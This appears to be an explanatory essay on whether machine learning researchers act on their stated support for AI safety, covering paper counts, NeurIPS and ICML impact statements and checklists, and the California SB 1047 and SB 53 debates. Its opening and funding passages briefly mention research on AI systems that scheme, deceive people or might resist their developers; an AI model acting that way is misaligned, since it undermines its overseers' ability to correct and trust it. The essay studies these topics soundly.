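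The share of safety papers depends heavily on how safety is defined. Ethics papers made up another 6.0% of Silva's 2025 total, so counting them as safety would roughly double the share, to 12%. Some of those papers would count as safety research under ESPAI's broader definition.

Very little of this research is directly about catastrophe. Silva found that interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training (teaching models to behave as people intend) account for 72% of safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) are mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or controlling AI systems that might resist their developers. In the other conference count, 101 of 2,328 papers (4.3%) fall into those categories. The threefold difference suggests that the sorting is unreliable for small topics, but the share is small in both counts.

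### Does a small share mean the support is insincere?

In 2023, 70% of ESPAI's respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority, and 1.5% of the papers in Silva's count were about safety. This gap isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because someone can want more safety research without doing it themselves, just as they can want more cancer research without becoming an oncologist. Doubling safety's share from its 2025 level would require about 7 in every 100 of the other papers to change subject, so the respondents could get the increase they wanted while most papers stayed on their current subjects.

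Changing subject is also expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used US National Institutes of Health data to estimate how much funding it takes to get scientists to change topic, and found that even a small shift required a substantial amount. These were mostly biomedical scientists, and machine learning researchers may find it easier to switch because they rarely need a laboratory. But they still have to learn a new literature, find a supervisor or collaborators who know it, and persuade someone to fund them.

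Money for safety research comes from few sources. Among the philanthropic funders that *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* tracked, Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 papers and the next largest in 10. O'Brien and colleagues suggest two other reasons why some areas of safety research are neglected: a shortage of specialists and limited access to advanced AI systems. For example, an academic who wants to study how the newest models deceive people may only have access to the public versions.

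Even AI safety and ethics researchers don't always do the research they value. Those who think studies with human participants are valuable often don't run them, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) found that they lacked time, funding and suitable participants. Career pressure did not rate highly in the survey overall, but it was a serious obstacle for some.

The growth in safety papers is somewhat more encouraging. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Even allowing for the roughly 10% of affiliations the team thinks it missed, most of the new work comes from people outside the dedicated safety organisations, as we would expect if ordinary researchers' support were sincere.

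Researchers could also be writing more safety papers because such papers have become a good way to get published. Growth sped up after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which gave researchers a new kind of system to study and attack, whereas the large rise in support in ESPAI came earlier, between 2016 and 2022. Alignment training makes chatbots both safer and more useful to customers. Silva reports that 37% of safety papers describe no harm in their abstracts, and some of the researchers who wrote them may just enjoy the problems.

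If researchers mainly want protection from everyday harms, their work should show up in the ethics category. That category's share stayed between 5% and 7% from 2020 to 2025, so concern about everyday harms is a hard way to explain the growth. However, many worried researchers may have been working on ethics all along.

A better test would check whether survey respondents who wanted more safety research later did any. Nobody appears to have done this. Outsiders can't, because ESPAI's public data are anonymous, but the organisers could ask respondents for permission to track their later work.

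### What authors write when they have to

Thinking about the harm their own work might do takes researchers much less effort than changing fields. The 20 computer scientists in *That's important, but* (Do and Jiang, 2023) generally said it was important to consider the unintended consequences of their research, but that they rarely did so. The main obstacles were the lack of a set procedure and an academic culture that rewards fast publication.

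In 2020, NeurIPS supplied a procedure. Every paper had to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers:

- 10% effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable"
- the average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences
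- the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words
- synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times

Ashurst and colleagues admit that the word counts are a crude measure, but a closer reading of the statements supports the same conclusion. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed 300 of them and found that some authors discussed only benefits.

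Most authors made some effort. The organisers had told theorists they could say the requirement didn't apply to them, and 75% of theory papers included a statement anyway. But in a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year, just under half had spent less than an hour on the statement, and respondents called it a burden. A year earlier, 59% of machine learning researchers had told Zhang and colleagues that institutions should carry out ethical reviews lasting at least an hour. The samples differ and one survey had only 50 respondents, so this is only weak evidence that researchers do less than they endorse.

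Authors had little to gain by putting more effort into their NeurIPS broader impact statements. The conference said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and Ashurst and colleagues conclude that the process encouraged minimal effort. The organisers also gave little guidance, and some authors seem to have confused the statement with the section of a grant application where scientists advertise the benefits of their work.

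NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. Checklists seem to make it even easier to do the minimum. EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, published its authors' checklist answers in 2025, and *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) found that 53% of main-track authors did not report discussing any potential risks of their work. When authors answered "no" to any question that required an explanation, 45% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing.

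Jinnath and Zhao treat such explanations as poor or made in bad faith, which is too harsh. "Not applicable to our work" is only five words long, but it may be true of a paper about grammar. However, some authors who answered "yes" on risks pointed to a section that discussed only technical limitations.

The biggest conferences asked for little in 2026:

| Conference | What authors had to do | The least they could do |
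|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Write an impact statement | Copy a stock sentence |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Fill in a checklist that covers societal impact | Answer "no" with a short reason |
| ICLR 2026 | Nothing, as the ethics statement was optional | Leave it out |

When a paper's impacts are the usual ones for machine learning, authors may copy a sentence ICML provides, which says the work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". But in its *Research Ethics*, ICML also expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks arising directly from their methods, and the organisers can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

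NeurIPS (2026) no longer requires a separate section on impact, and any discussion of harms counts towards the page limit, so it competes with the results for space. According to the checklist printed in *FormCoach* (2025), a paper about AI fitness coaching, submissions without the checklist are rejected, but answering "no" generally doesn't lead to rejection. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticizes such checklists for teaching researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy. ICLR encourages an ethics statement only from authors who think their paper raises ethical questions, and has kept that policy for 2027.

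These habits are a poor guide to what researchers think about catastrophe, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may be right that her new method for compressing images adds nothing to it. The habits do suggest that researchers put little effort into a duty when doing it badly has no consequences, even in a profession whose members say they want more attention to safety.

### California's SB 1047

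A law with penalties is a tougher test. In February 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which in its final form applied to AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to test whether it could cause or help someone cause a "critical harm", such as a biological attack that killed many people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer would also have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a developer broke these rules and someone got hurt, the state's attorney general could have sued for a share of the model's training cost.

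The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that governments should regulate applications of AI and leave research and development alone. He expected that developers would stop releasing their models openly if they were liable for what others did with them, and that this would hurt start-ups and universities far more than Meta. He also thought the bill was based on an imaginary danger of extinction.

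Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain who once compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, made a similar case against the bill. He wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that it makes more sense to regulate those products than the motor. A motor maker, he argued, can't guarantee that nobody will use its motors in a bomb. He also thought the bill's requirements were so vague that developers would spend their time on paperwork and lawyers.

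Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, shared the worry about open models and academic research. She added that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes, but said she favoured AI legislation in general.

The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They had answers to most of this:

- Someone who uses a chatbot to design a virus isn't selling a product that a regulator can inspect, so the developer may be the only one who can test for the danger in time.
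- The $100 million threshold would exempt almost every start-up and university.
- The duty to be able to shut a model down covered only copies under the developer's control.
- Developers had to take reasonable care, not guarantee safety, and people harmed by a careless company can often sue it already.
- Leading companies had promised in May 2024 to do much of this testing voluntarily.

The first answer works well for the disasters the bill covered. Ng's motor argument works better for something like hiring software, where a regulator can inspect the business using the model. But LeCun had a point about open models, because anyone can modify a model once its weights are public, and under SB 1047 the original developer would have stayed responsible for cheaply modified copies. A company that kept its model on its own servers would have faced less of that risk.

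People who do want regulation could also object to the bill's choice of target. In his veto message, Newsom said that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, reports that researchers still disagree about thresholds based on computing power. Some consider them useful if governments design them well, some think they are a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside other measures.

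Ng and Li mostly objected to liability and to regulating models. Neither mainly argued that testing is useless, and a rule requiring medical chatbots to pass a safety test would fit Ng's position. LeCun's last objection goes further, because someone who thinks a danger is imaginary has no reason to want tests for it. His employer, Meta, also had the most to lose, as the leading American developer of open models. Ng sat on Amazon's board and invested in start-ups. Some supporters had interests too, since a co-sponsor of the bill, the Center for AI Safety, works to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

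The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a sceptic who has put the chance of extinction at a few percent at most, urged Newsom to sign the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also urged him to sign, though their views on the chance of extinction are unknown.

These are a few prominent people. Most researchers said nothing in public, which doesn't mean they were indifferent. Bommasani believes that a sizeable part of the NeurIPS community dislikes politics and thinks the conference should stay out of policy.

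### What changed with SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead a group on how California should regulate advanced AI. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency from developers, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener drew on it for SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The law took effect in January 2026.

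| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Models above a cost and computing threshold | Developers of models above the same computing threshold, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue |
| Testing | Compulsory before release | Large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and a summary of the results |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
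| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept roughly the same target as SB 1047 but dropped the heaviest liability, so reactions to it help to separate objections to the target from objections to the liability. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and prominent critic of SB 1047, praised SB 53's restraint. LeCun does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 53. For Meta and Ball at least, the target seems to have mattered less than the liability and the limits on release.

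In 2025, Ng supported a proposed ban on state AI laws and criticised New York's RAISE Act, which at that point would have forbidden releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. He was more favourable towards a Texas law after it was narrowed to particular uses of AI. These positions are consistent with what he said about SB 1047, which suggests he was sincere.

Narayanan and Kapoor are the clearest examples of sceptics who favour binding rules. They recommend transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 contains versions of all three.

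But SB 53 is a much easier law to accept than SB 1047. Several leading companies were already publishing safety policies when it passed, and it doesn't require anyone to run a particular test or undergo an outside audit. A researcher who supports SB 53 may still oppose compulsory testing.

A new Illinois law is the closest thing to a test of whether researchers act on their support for audits. It is the first to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster ("Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", July 2026). Specialists almost unanimously supported such audits in 2023, but neither LeCun nor Ng seems to have commented publicly on the law.
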